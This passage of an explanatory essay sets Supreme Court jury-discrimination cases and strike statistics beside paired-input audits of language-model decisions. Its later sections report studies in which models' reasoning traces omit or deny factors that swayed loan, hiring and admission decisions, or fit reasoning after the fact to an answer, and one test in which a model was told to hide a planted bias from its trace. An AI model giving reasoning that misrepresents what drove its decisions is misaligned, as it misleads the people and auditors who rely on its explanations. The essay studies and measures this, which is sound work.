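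| Juror | People in the case she or he knew | Defence witnesses among them | Connection to the victims' side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carolyn Wright (black, struck) | 34 | 19 | The shop owner's family had sued her |
| Pamela Chesteen (white, kept) | 31 | 14 | Friend of the owner's daughter |
| Bobby Lester (white, kept) | 27 | about 6 | Related to the owner by marriage |
| Harold Waller (white, kept) | 18 | about 6 | Served on a school board with a victim |

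Chesteen and Lester had also met members of Flowers's family as customers at the bank where they worked. If knowing several defence witnesses was a problem, it was almost as much of a problem for Chesteen as for Wright. The comparison with Lester and Waller is weaker because they knew far fewer defence witnesses and had close ties to the victims.

The majority also compared how many questions the prosecutor asked each group. He asked the five struck black jurors 145 questions, an average of 29 each, and the eleven seated white jurors 12, or about one each. He asked Dianne Copper, a black woman, 18 follow-up questions about her ties to Flowers's family and to witnesses. When Tashia Cunningham, who was also black, said she did not work closely with Flowers's sister, he called a witness to contradict her. The majority found no sign that he had investigated white jurors in this way.

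Unequal questioning can prevent a useful comparison. Almost anyone who answers enough questions will say something a lawyer can cite as a neutral reason for a strike, and jurors who aren't questioned leave little in the transcript to compare. Kavanaugh wrote that prosecutors "can decline to seek what they do not want to find" about white jurors. He added that unequal questioning does not violate *Batson* by itself, because there may be ordinary reasons for it.

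Thomas thought the difference in questioning had ordinary explanations. The prosecutor asked Wright only five of the 145 questions, so nearly all of them went to jurors whose strikes the majority did not rule unlawful. Lawyers question people more when an answer worries them, and Flowers's own lawyers asked the white jurors they struck about 40 questions each. The prosecutor also asked the whole group general questions, such as whether anyone was related to Flowers, and followed up with those who said yes. Flowers's family was prominent in Winona's black community, and his lawyers had conceded that more of the black jurors knew the parties.

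Thomas also explained why a prosecutor might not question a white juror. If Lester was close to the victims' families, questions about his impartiality could only help the defence remove him, which is why the defence asked him more than 60. So a lawyer who doesn't ask about a subject may still care about it.

These objections seriously weaken the raw totals as evidence, because the totals combine jurors who had very different things to explain. They matter less for a comparison on a single subject, such as how closely the prosecutor examined each juror's ties to Flowers's family. Even on that subject, the justices disagreed about the facts. Kavanaugh wrote that Chesteen received no individual follow-up about those ties. Thomas answered that the prosecutor had confirmed during the group session that Chesteen and Lester both had "just a working relationship" with the family. Copper, by contrast,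 had worked with Flowers's father and sister and said she might lean towards him.

Kavanaugh also counted factual mistakes against the prosecutor, who had wrongly said that Wright worked with Flowers's sister and that another struck juror was his aunt. Thomas considered these trivial mistakes in a hurried hearing, and pointed out that the second woman was related to Flowers's family by marriage. Kavanaugh agreed that honest lawyers make mistakes, but thought a series of them about black jurors was telling when other evidence also suggested discrimination.

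The majority relied on both the comparison and the prosecutor's record of strikes across the six trials. Kavanaugh accepted that the strike against Wright might have been permissible in another context. Alito joined the majority but wrote that he would have upheld the conviction without this unusual history.

### Must the jurors match in every respect?

Thomas argued in *Miller-El* that two jurors are comparable only if every reason the prosecutor gave applies to both. The majority refused to require an identical white juror because that would make *Batson* unworkable. Souter wrote that people "are not products of a set of cookie cutters". The Court followed the same approach in *Flowers*.

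Arithmetic supports the majority. Suppose that a prosecutor keeps eleven white jurors, and that each reason for a strike applies to half of them, independently of the other reasons. On average, one reason will apply to five or six of the eleven, and all three of three reasons will apply to between one and two. With five reasons, there will usually be no juror to whom all five apply. Under Thomas's rule, a lawyer could avoid comparison by adding reasons, whether or not any of them mattered.

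But a strike may also rest on a combination of reasons, none of which would be enough alone. A prosecutor might accept one juror who knows the defendant's father and another who owes money to the victim's family, but strike a juror who does both. A court that tests each reason separately could then call an honest strike a pretext. Wright's strike raised this problem, because the majority could point to white jurors with similar acquaintances but none with a similar lawsuit. The majority answered that the prosecutor had not relied on the lawsuit alone and had not explained how a debt she had paid off years earlier would affect her. Thomas found the connection obvious, since the owner's daughter had helped to bring the suit and was a witness at the trial.

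He also pointed to Alexander Robinson, a black man whom the prosecutor accepted and who was a customer at a shop where Flowers's brother worked. The trial judge had concluded that the prosecutor was distinguishing between customers and co-workers of the family, which would explain why he kept Robinson, Chesteen and Lester but struck Wright and Copper. Robinson's acceptance is the best evidence for the prosecutor, because it suggests that he applied the distinction to people of both races. The majority gave it less weight because it thought the prosecutor might have accepted one black juror to disguise a pattern.

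### What if only one of several reasons is false?

The prosecutor in *Snyder* gave two reasons for striking Brooks, his nervousness and his student teaching, and described each as the "main" one. Comparing Brooks with other jurors could test the student-teaching reason, but nobody could check from a transcript whether he had looked nervous. Because the trial judge had allowed the strike without explanation, the majority did not defer to him about the nervousness. It then treated the false student-teaching reason as evidence of a discriminatory motive, and found nothing in the record suggesting that the prosecutor would have struck Brooks for nervousness alone.

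Thomas objected that the trial judge had ruled immediately after the lawyers argued about nervousness, and had interrupted the prosecutor to do so. He argued that if the ruling was ambiguous, an appeals court should not assume it rested on the bad reason.

The majority left open whether a prosecutor can save a partly discriminatory strike by proving that he would have made it anyway, and said only that no weaker showing could save it. This seems a sensible way to treat a list of reasons. One false reason does not prove the others false, but it makes the lawyer less believable, and a judge has little cause to presume that an untested reason would have led to the same strike.

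### Comparing for the first time on appeal

A defence lawyer has to make the comparison quickly, usually without a transcript. Flowers's sixth trial involved 156 potential jurors over several days. Thomas cited these conditions to excuse the prosecutor's mistakes, but they also make it hard for the defence to remember which white juror said what.

Appeal lawyers have a transcript and more time, but they can no longer question the jurors. In *Snyder*, Alito warned that late comparisons "may be very misleading", because further questions at trial might have shown that two jurors were not really alike. He compared them anyway because the trial judge had thoroughly explored the jurors' conflicting obligations. Thomas objected that nobody had mentioned Laws at trial or any of the three times Louisiana's highest court considered the case. That court had compared jurors itself, but had used other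 white jurors. In *Miller-El*, where Thomas raised a similar objection, the majority answered that the comparison was a new argument about old evidence rather than new evidence, because the state courts already had the transcript of the jurors' answers.

The U.S. Supreme Court has therefore made such comparisons itself, but it has not required every state court to do so. In *Pitchford*, the defence set out detailed comparisons only on appeal. The Court ruled for the defendant but reaffirmed that a party must normally raise an objection at trial. Gorsuch noted in dissent that states may make their own rules about this. If comparison is often the only way to prove a violation, as the majority remarked, many cases will depend on those rules.

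Tony Terrell Clark's case shows how serious the consequences of not comparing similar jurors can be. A Mississippi jury convicted him of killing a 13-year-old boy in a shop in 2014 and sentenced him to death. Corpuz (2026), in *US Supreme Court won’t take up Mississippi death row inmate’s appeal*, reports that the prosecution used seven peremptory strikes against black people and that the jury had eleven white members and one black member. Justice Sotomayor (2026), in *Clark v. Mississippi*, wrote that prosecutors had struck black jurors at more than five times the rate of white jurors and had specially investigated some of the best-qualified black jurors. In a 2023 dissent, she had described a double standard in which the prosecution struck black jurors who did not take the hardest line in favour of the death penalty but kept white jurors who had serious doubts about it.

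The Mississippi Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2022, partly because Clark's trial lawyers had not compared the black and white jurors, and it declined to make the comparison itself. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the case in 2023. Sotomayor's account of the double standard comes from her dissent from that refusal, and no court has ruled that it is right.

Clark then argued that his lawyers had failed him. The Mississippi court rejected this too, and its approach would require him to show that a successful *Batson* challenge would have changed the trial's outcome. Sotomayor called that standard "almost certainly wrong" in June 2026. A defendant could meet it only by arguing that black jurors would have voted differently, which is the assumption *Batson* forbids prosecutors to make. She still agreed that the Court should not take the case, because Clark had not challenged the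 state court's separate finding that his lawyers performed adequately.

### The jurors in the room

A court can compare a struck juror only with the other people in the jury pool. The prosecutor in *Flowers* asked all the prospective jurors whether Tardy Furniture had sued them, and only two said yes, both black women he later struck, so his other choices could not show whether he would have kept a white juror with the same debt. Ties to Flowers's family raised a similar problem, because black jurors were more likely to have them. Thomas doubted that any statistical study could account for everything that matters to a lawyer choosing a jury, including a juror's tone of voice and facial expression. The justices could compare Wright with a bank teller who knew almost as many people in the case, but they could not test whether the prosecutor would have struck a white woman with Wright's old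 debt, job and acquaintances.

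## How can the same comparison be run on a language model?

An auditor of a language model can create the comparison that the justices lacked in *Flowers* by running a paired test on two files that differ only in race. If the runs are separate, the first decision cannot affect the second. The auditor can also repeat the test thousands of times.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, made this argument about algorithms that screen people for jobs, credit, university places or pretrial release. They accepted that nobody can tell what such an algorithm will do by reading its code. But anyone with access can run it and see how the decision changes when one feature of the applicant changes. Asking a person how they would have decided if that feature had been different reveals much less.

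The argument holds only if auditors can test the system that made the decision. Kleinberg and colleagues wanted the law to make developers store their algorithms and training data and open them to experiments. They warned that without safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. For a language model, the auditor needs the exact version that made the decision, the instructions it received and the original file. A bank that has moved to a newer model cannot rerun last year's refusals unless someone kept the old model.

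Their algorithms also took a list of features and produced a score, so an experimenter could change a single entry. A language model takes prose as input, so to change an applicant's race, the auditor has to change the wording, which may affect the answer in other ways. The model may also give different answers to the same file on different runs.

### From candidate factors to flipped decisions

In early audits, researchers chose which factors to vary, so they could detect only the influence of those factors. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a visa or approve a mortgage. The researchers filled each scenario with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, producing 9,450 prompts. The model favoured women, non-binary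 people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60.

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the choice of factors for their study of unverbalized biases. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar files. A language model reads three files from each group and proposes factors that might sway a biased reader, with instructions for adding each factor to a file or removing it. It does not see any decisions by the model under test.
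2. A second language model follows the instructions and writes two versions of each file. A third checks a sample of these pairs and rejects the factor unless at least 75 percent of them differ in little besides that factor.
3. The tested model decides on some of the original files. If it cites a factor as a reason in more than 30 percent of its traces, the pipeline drops the factor, because the traces already disclose it.
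4. The tested model decides on both versions of 200 files. The pipeline doubles the sample at each later stage until the evidence is strong, a strong result looks unlikely or the files run out.
5. The pipeline finds the pairs in which the decision flipped, and drops the factor if the traces cite it in more than 30 percent of those cases.
6. A statistical test, McNemar's test, checks whether the flips go in one direction more often than chance would explain.

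### McNemar's test with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor gives a language model 2,500 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's religion. The model makes the same decision on both applications in 2,132 pairs. It approves only the applicant from a minority religion in 230 pairs, and only the applicant from the majority religion in 138.

McNemar's test uses only the 368 pairs that flipped. If religion made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, so the auditor would expect about 184 in each direction. The test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

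(230 − 138)² / (230 + 138) = 92² / 368 = 23

For a single factor, chance alone produces a result above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time. But an auditor who tests 100 irrelevant factors against that threshold should expect about five false alarms. The pipeline therefore divides the 5 percent by the number of factors it tests, a method called the Bonferroni correction. With 100 factors, the threshold rises to about 12, and a result of 23 is still well above that.

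The surplus of 92 approvals is 3.7 percent of 2,500, the same as the real effect of religion on Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated that an imbalance that large would arise by chance about one time in a million.

A single flipped pair is much weaker evidence than the count of flips. The pipeline runs each version once, with settings that let the model's answers vary, so some decisions would flip even if the auditor changed nothing. These random flips should roughly cancel out, leaving the surplus. Nobody can tell which of the 230 flips belong to that surplus, so even a striking pair of traces is only an illustration.

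### What the seven models did

The tasks were choosing whom to interview for a software job (1,336 résumés), approving loans (2,500 applications) and admitting students to university (1,500 applications). The seven models, all from 2025, were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The pipeline found 52 unverbalized influences, which changed approval rates by 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. The table gives some examples.

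| What the model favoured | Model and task | Effect (percentage points) | How often traces cited it when the decision flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Formal writing | Gemma 3 27B, loans | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Being female | Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Fluent Spanish | QwQ-32B, hiring | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 3.7 | 12.4% |
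| Good English | Gemma 3 12B, loans | 3.5 | 1.0% |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group, whereas the disputed strikes in the jury cases mostly removed black jurors. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected when they trained models to avoid discrimination, but say they have no direct evidence of this. The hiring task covered only one occupation, so it cannot show whether the models would favour women applying for nursing jobs. The hiring effects match those Karvonen and Marks had found on the same résumés using factors they chose by hand.

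The figure of 52 overstates the variety of effects, because the pipeline often tested one idea in several forms. In hiring, it counted six tests of gender separately, some of which changed pronouns and others changed first names. For 17 of the 52 effects, the 95 percent confidence interval includes zero. These intervals are probably too wide, because the method for calculating them treats the two versions as separate samples and ignores the pairing that McNemar's test uses.

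An effect of 3 points would change about 30 decisions in every 1,000. Some much larger effects did appear in the traces. In one hiring test, living in the employer's city rather than a distant country raised the interview rate by 20 points, and the model cited location in its traces every time the decision flipped. Reading the traces would therefore have revealed the effect of location but missed the smaller effects in the table.

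To check the method, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to let a particular factor decide its answer. They tested 20 factors in two directions each, and told the model either to keep the factor out of its trace or to mention it, which made 80 cases. The pipeline detected 34 of the 40 cases where the model was told to hide the factor, and got the direction right each time. It correctly excluded all 40 cases where the model was told to mention the factor, for an overall accuracy of 92.5 percent.

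However, the planted biases were much stronger than the natural ones. The secret instructions told the model to "always" approve one group and reject the other, so detecting these biases does not show that the pipeline reliably detects a shift of 3 points. None of the 80 cases involved a factor that had no influence, so they also do not measure how often the pipeline raises a false alarm.

The whole study required about 2.3 million decisions on edited files and cost roughly $5,000. Curtis Flowers was tried six times, and each jury was chosen from a different pool.

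### Contradictory answers to mirrored questions

An auditor can show that two loan decisions conflict but may not know which one is wrong, because a loan application may have no clearly right answer. Factual questions avoid this problem because they have right answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models whether one thing was larger, later or further south than another, then asked again with the names reversed. A model that answers no to both questions has contradicted itself.

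One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the river was south of the salt flat, it correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. The reason given in one trace was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. That reason also implies that the salt flat is south of the river, but when the researchers reversed the question, the model answered no in 126 of 200 runs. The reason given in one trace for the reversed question was that "south of" had no practical meaning for places on different continents.

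This resembles the comparison of Brooks and Laws in *Snyder*, but it is better controlled because the two questions are about the same places and differ only in the order in which the places appear.

Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 pairs of mirrored questions and ran each question ten times on 15 models. They counted a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the less accurate answer followed a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. The share of pairs that met both conditions ranged from 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13.49 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Earlier versions of the study had reported 3.2 to 19.6 percent. The rates fell when the researchers removed ambiguous questions, so ambiguity had caused some of the apparent contradictions.

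Many of the remaining contradictory pairs may also have an innocent explanation. A model may give different release dates for a film in its two traces because the new wording makes it recall a different date. Its reasoning could then follow faithfully from the wrong fact. Among the eight models with at least 30 contradictory pairs, changed facts alone accounted for a median of 52 percent of the pairs. In a median of 18 percent, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, as with the river. Faulty recall cannot explain those pairs, so they are the best evidence that the model fitted its reasoning to an answer.

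### When an edit changes more than one thing

Paired inputs come closer than real jurors can to the exact match Justice Thomas wanted, but an edit often changes more than the auditor intended. In the study of hiring, loans and admissions, Arcuschin and colleagues rejected 235 of 556 candidate factors, or 42 percent, for this reason. For example, the editing model added achievements to make a résumé longer. It also turned an associate degree into a bachelor's when it replaced a community college with Harvard to make the school more prestigious.

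Some factors are hard to separate even with careful editing. For example, QwQ-32B may have favoured fluent Spanish as a skill or as a sign of ethnicity. In a follow-up with four other models, the researchers added fluency in different languages to the same résumés. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German changed it by no more than 2.5 points. This suggests that ethnicity had some influence, but each comparison used only 200 pairs, and none passed the full pipeline.

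Even changing one word can wrongly suggest bias, because a model may change its answers about as often when a question is reworded with the same meaning. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers. When they kept the gender the same and reworded a sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed 14.1 percent. The difference was small enough to be chance.

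They therefore recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes about as much text. When they added this control to an earlier study of medical advice, using two of Meta's Llama models, only 5 of 120 tests still showed an effect, and none of those 5 involved gender.

This is a serious objection to audits that only count changed answers. It matters less for McNemar's test, because general sensitivity to wording should cause about as many flips in one direction as in the other. In the invented loan example, 14.7 percent of decisions flipped, which is close to the rate for harmless rewording, but too many of the flips went in one direction to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues found a similar contrast in short biographies of professors and nurses. Making the subject female lowered the odds that Qwen3-32B gave to "professor" by about 40 percent but changed hardly any final answers,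 because the model usually gave one occupation a much higher probability than the other.

Wording can still push decisions in one direction. For instance, if the edited files for one group are consistently more formal or more detailed, McNemar's test will detect the resulting difference in decisions, and the auditor may mistakenly attribute it to group membership. A matched paraphrase would help catch this, but the pipeline does not include one.

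Yang and colleagues also applied their control to the scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues, again with Llama models. The raw effects reached one unit of log-odds in favour of black applicants, enough to raise an approval probability from 50 to 73 percent. Yet none of the 14 demographic comparisons changed the answers significantly more than paraphrasing did. The original result for Claude 2.0 may still be right, since the new tests used a different model. They also measured how far answers moved but not in which direction, so they could have missed a consistent lean.

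### When does a trace cite a factor?

The pipeline uses another language model, GPT-5-mini, to judge whether a trace cites a factor as a reason. Two of the researchers labelled 100 examples by hand, and the judge agreed with their consensus on 84. When it disagreed, it more often marked a factor as cited when the humans had not. The same kind of error caused all six misses in the test with planted biases. This tendency makes the pipeline miss some undisclosed influences, but also makes it less likely to report a disclosed influence as undisclosed.

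The definition of citing is also a problem, because Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as cited even if the trace dismisses it as "not a factor". Grok 4.1 Fast often comments on demographics, and in one loan trace it called them irrelevant to financial underwriting. Partly because of such comments, the pipeline reported only three unverbalized influences for Grok. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers treat the same kind of comment as one the judge should not have counted.

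In an audit, a denial that a factor mattered should count against the trace. If an applicant's heritage changes the decision, a trace that describes heritage as irrelevant is more misleading than one that omits it. Courts also don't accept a bare denial of discrimination as a reason for a strike. An auditor could use separate categories for traces that include the factor as a reason, traces that include a denial that it mattered, and traces that omit it.

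A model's trace can also cite a proxy for a trait instead of the trait itself. If the model praises an applicant for belonging to a club that mostly admits people of one religion, the judge may not connect the club with religion.

### Factors nobody thought to test

The pipeline tests only the factors a language model proposes after reading 30 files. It also misses some real effects. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that, at typical sample sizes, it has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 4 to 5 points and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. When they ran it five times on Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions, it found an effect of gender every time but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice. A factor's absence from the results is therefore weak evidence that it has no influence. People who know the field can add factors the model omitted, but this would not make small effects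 easier to detect.

Open-ended tasks make the list of possible factors much longer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) runs experiments with altered prompts to find behaviour that a reader could not predict from the trace. In one example, a model planned a historical timeline that included President Woodrow Wilson. In 27 of 30 runs, the trace discussed geopolitics but did not mention how the timeline would portray Wilson. The other three traces stated that he was neutral, although the prompt had stated the opposite. An auditor who checked only for familiar biases such as race and gender would have had no reason to examine the portrayal of Wilson.

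### Counting the doubts in a trace

An auditor could also count the doubts in a model's traces about applicants from each group, to look for a counterpart to the unequal questioning in *Flowers*. This approach is untested, and the comparison is loose because a doubt in a trace, unlike a lawyer's question, doesn't get an answer from the applicant.

Arcuschin and colleagues give an example with two versions of a loan application from a 55-year-old janitor in Dayton, Ohio, who reported an income of $156,564 and had a credit score of 567. When the file described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When the file described him as African American, the model called the same figure a "strong income level" and approved the loan. The suspicion is reasonable, since few janitors earn that much, but it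 applies equally to both versions.

To find out whether this happens regularly, an auditor could remove the group labels and final decisions from the traces, have a judge mark every fact that a trace questions, and apply McNemar's test to the marks. Suppose that, in 1,000 pairs, the model questions only the white applicant's income 90 times and only the black applicant's income 50 times. The test statistic is (90 − 50)² / 140, or about 11.4, well above the threshold of 3.84 for a single test.

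Thomas's ordinary explanations for the unequal questioning would not account for a difference here, because paired files contain the same facts apart from the group. But a model that rejects an application will list more problems with it, so the decision may be what produces the doubts. The auditor should therefore also count doubts in pairs where both applicants got the same result. If the model approves both but questions only one group's income, the auditor has found unequal scrutiny that approval rates would not reveal.

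A method from *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) could help establish the order of events. It divides each of two paired traces into ten equal parts and makes the model answer after each part, to measure how the gap between the two decisions develops. If the gap usually opened just after a doubt about income, the doubt might have contributed to it. If the gap was already there at the start, the doubt would look more like a justification.

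## What can a pattern of strikes prove?

A court can count the strikes a prosecutor has already made, but it cannot change a juror's race and rerun the strike. The basic measure is the *strike rate*, which is the number of jurors in a group whom a lawyer struck divided by the number the lawyer had the chance to strike. Dividing the rate for black jurors by the rate for all other jurors gives the ratio of strike rates. A ratio of 1 means the lawyer struck both groups at the same rate.

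A pattern of strikes is stronger evidence when it is compared with the pool of jurors the prosecutor could have struck. In *A Stubborn Legacy*, Grosso and O'Brien (2012) therefore left out jurors whom a judge had already excused and jurors who came up after the prosecutor had run out of strikes. They also describe an older Louisiana study in which 44 percent of the struck jurors were black, in a parish where 18 percent of residents were. That comparison is weaker because the people who came to court may not have had the same racial makeup as the parish.

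In *Pitchford*, the prosecutor struck four of five black jurors, which was enough to require the prosecutor to give reasons. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling, noted that defendants also commonly use such statistics at step three. At that step, it helps to know how often the same numbers would occur by chance.

### The chance of removing every black juror

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Foster v. Chatman* (2016) provides the numbers for a worked example. At Timothy Foster's 1987 murder trial in Georgia, the pool had 42 qualified jurors, four of them black. The prosecution used nine of its ten strikes, removing all four black jurors and five of the other 38. The strike rates were 100 percent and 13 percent respectively, a ratio of 7.6.

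Suppose the prosecutor had instead drawn nine names from a hat. If a pool of N jurors includes K members of a group, and a lawyer makes n strikes at random, the chance of removing exactly i members of the group is

C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution. For the chance of removing at least k members, one adds the results for k, k + 1 and so on, up to K or n, whichever is smaller.

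In Foster's trial, the prosecutor struck nine of 42 jurors. There are 111,930 ways to choose four jurors from 42, and in 126 of them all four are among the nine struck. If the strikes had been random, the chance that they would include four particular jurors would therefore have been 126 in 111,930, or about 0.1 percent.

This is the chance of seeing the pattern if the strikes were random. The chance that the strikes were random, given the pattern, also depends on how common discrimination is and on the other evidence.

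Luck is still a poor explanation for the strikes when the calculation accounts for how Foster's jury was selected. The clerk called jurors one at a time until the two sides had accepted twelve, so some of the 42 may never have come up. If the clerk had called only 30, including all four black jurors, the chance of striking all four at random would rise to about 0.5 percent. The prosecution also chose its ten targets in advance, and its files later showed that they included all five black jurors who had qualified, one of whom the judge then excused. Ten random choices from 42 would include all five about 0.03 percent of the time.

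But the calculation tests only whether luck could explain the strikes. A prosecutor who strikes everyone with doubts about the death penalty may remove more black jurors without considering race, and the calculation cannot distinguish that prosecutor from one who discriminates. In *Foster*, the justices examined the reasons for two of the strikes, rather than relying on a calculation like this, and ruled for Foster.

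### Why one trial says so little

The result changes quickly if the pool has fewer black jurors. The table keeps the 42 jurors and nine strikes.

| Black jurors in the pool | Chance that random strikes remove all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.1% |

When a prosecutor strikes the only black juror because of race, the p-value will never fall below the usual 5 percent threshold, however blatant the motive. With two black jurors, it falls below the threshold only if the prosecutor strikes both.

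Even with four black jurors, the test often misses bias. Random strikes would remove three or more of them 2.6 percent of the time and two or more about 20 percent of the time, so only three or four strikes would be statistically significant. A biased prosecutor who has an even chance of striking each black juror and about an 18 percent chance of striking anyone else would remove at least three of the four in only 5 trials out of 16, so the test's *power*, its chance of detecting a real effect, is about 31 percent. A judge who treats an unremarkable count as proof of fairness would be wrong about this prosecutor in most trials.

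Counting strikes across several trials can give stronger evidence than counting them in one. Suppose a prosecutor has nine strikes in each of ten trials, each with 42 jurors, two of them black, and strikes one of the two every time. Random strikes would remove at least one black juror in 39 percent of such trials, but over ten trials they would remove ten or more of the twenty black jurors only about 0.4 percent of the time.

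### North Carolina's capital trials

Grosso and O'Brien applied this approach to 173 capital trials in North Carolina, covering all but one of the prisoners on the state's death row in July 2010. Their data included 7,400 jurors whom prosecutors could have struck. Most of the jurors had stated their race on a questionnaire or in court, and lawyers on the research team looked up most of the others in public records. When the team tested this method on jurors whose race it already knew, the race they found in the records was correct 97.9 percent of the time.

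Prosecutors struck 636 of 1,208 black jurors (52.6 percent) and 1,592 of 6,185 others (25.7 percent), so they struck black jurors at about twice the rate of others. Pollitt and Warren cited these percentages.

Views on the death penalty could have caused a gap like this. In a 2003 Gallup poll, 67 percent of white respondents supported the death penalty, compared with 39 percent of black respondents. Judges had already excused jurors who could never vote for a death sentence, but people with milder doubts remained. The researchers therefore recorded about 65 characteristics for a random sample of 1,753 jurors, and two people coded each juror separately.

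The researchers first excluded from the analysis jurors who had reservations about the death penalty. Among the rest, prosecutors struck 44.5 percent of black jurors and 20.8 percent of others. The researchers then excluded anyone who was unemployed, who knew someone involved in the trial, or who had been accused of a crime or was close to someone who had. The rates fell to 39.7 and 19.0 percent, but the ratio stayed at about 2.

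Finally, they used logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. It works with odds instead of rates. A 50 percent chance of a strike means odds of 1 to 1, and a 75 percent chance means odds of 3 to 1. Reservations about the death penalty multiplied the odds of a strike by 11.4, and being black multiplied them by 2.48, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.71 to 3.58. They write in the introduction that prosecutors struck black jurors at about 2.5 times the rate for others, but that figure matches the odds ratio, and the ratio of rates is about 2.

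The uncontrolled counts give an odds ratio of about 3.2, so the controls may account for part of the gap, although the two estimates come from different samples. No combination of controls the researchers tried eliminated the effect of race. O'Brien and Grosso (2023), in *Report on North Carolina Jury Selection Study*, extended the data to 176 trials and estimated that being black multiplied the odds of being struck by 2.61.

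### One Mississippi prosecutor's office

Doug Evans, the district attorney who prosecuted Flowers, struck 41 of the 42 black jurors he could have removed in Flowers's trials (Guo, 2026, *Batson's Blind Spot*). Journalists at APM Reports examined whether this was typical of his office. They found 418 trials from 1992 to 2017, with usable records of race and strikes for 225 (Craft, 2018, *Mississippi D.A. Doug Evans has long history of striking Black people from juries*).

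The office had struck 50 percent of eligible black jurors and 11 percent of eligible white jurors, a ratio of about 4.4. For 89 of the trials, the journalists had full transcripts of the questioning and could control for more than 60 variables. The odds of being struck were about six and a half times as high for a black juror as for a white juror who had given similar answers. O'Brien and Grosso describe a reanalysis of these 89 trials by DeCamp and DeCamp, who matched black jurors with otherwise similar jurors of other races and found that prosecutors were 4.51 times as likely to strike the black jurors.

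The finished juries showed much less of this, because defence lawyers offset many of the prosecution's strikes by using 91 percent of their own on white jurors. The juries were 32 percent black, compared with 39 percent of the people who had reported for selection. Anyone who audited only the juries would have seen this modest shortfall and missed most of what the prosecutors did.

Craft states that the analysis does not prove that the prosecutors struck jurors because they were black. Evans's office declined to be interviewed, and the transcripts may not include everything that influenced the strikes.

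### What else could produce the gap?

No database records how a juror looked at the prosecutor. Grosso and O'Brien concede this, but answer that a juror's manner could explain the gap only if it was common and strongly associated with race. For example, suppose prosecutors strike every juror with a hostile manner and 20 percent of everyone else. To produce the North Carolina strike rates, about 40 percent of black jurors would need to have that manner, but only about 7 percent of other jurors. This seems unlikely, and a prosecutor's impression of hostility may depend on the juror's race, as Marshall warned.

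It is harder to rule out that lawyers were responding to attitudes they sensed but nobody stated. Grosso and O'Brien cite a study of 317 capital trials in Philadelphia, where prosecutors struck 51 percent of black jurors and 26 percent of comparable non-black jurors, while defence lawyers struck 26 percent and 54 percent. These figures are consistent with two explanations. Both sides may have been reacting to real differences in sympathy for the prosecution, or they may have used race to guess at those sympathies, which *Batson* prohibits even if the guess is often right.

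Combining trials can also create a racial gap in strike rates that no prosecutor caused. In an invented example, one prosecutor strikes 40 percent of jurors of each race, from a pool of 50 black and 50 white jurors. Another strikes 20 percent of each race, from a pool of 10 black and 90 white jurors. Together they strike 22 of 60 black jurors, or 37 percent, and 38 of 140 white jurors, or 27 percent. Neither has discriminated, but the combined rates differ because the prosecutor who strikes more jurors also has a pool with a larger share of black jurors.

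The solution is to compare jurors within each trial before combining the results. Grosso and O'Brien calculated the strike rates for black jurors and for others separately in each of the 166 trials with at least one eligible black juror, then averaged them across trials. On average, prosecutors struck 56.0 percent of black jurors and 24.8 percent of others, so combining the trials had not produced the gap. The same precaution applies to significance tests. An analyst can use the hypergeometric formula to calculate the expected number of black jurors that random strikes would remove in each trial, add up those numbers, and compare the total with the number actually struck.

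Strikes within a trial also affect one another, because a lawyer who uses a strike on one juror has fewer left for the next. Ordinary logistic regression treats each decision as independent, which can make a result look more certain than it is. Grosso and O'Brien checked for this dependence and found that strike decisions within the same trial were no more alike than decisions in different trials. They concluded that their estimate was, if anything, cautious.

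Their sample is also unusual because every trial ended in a death sentence. The funders included the Center for Death Penalty Litigation, which represents prisoners on North Carolina's death row. But O'Brien and Grosso cite separate research on more than 1,300 felony trials in the state in 2011, in which prosecutors removed black jurors at twice the rate of white jurors. Prosecutors also reviewed the race data during hearings in 2012 and found only a few errors. The gap is therefore well established, but it is still unclear how much of it was due to race.

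### From a pattern to a single strike

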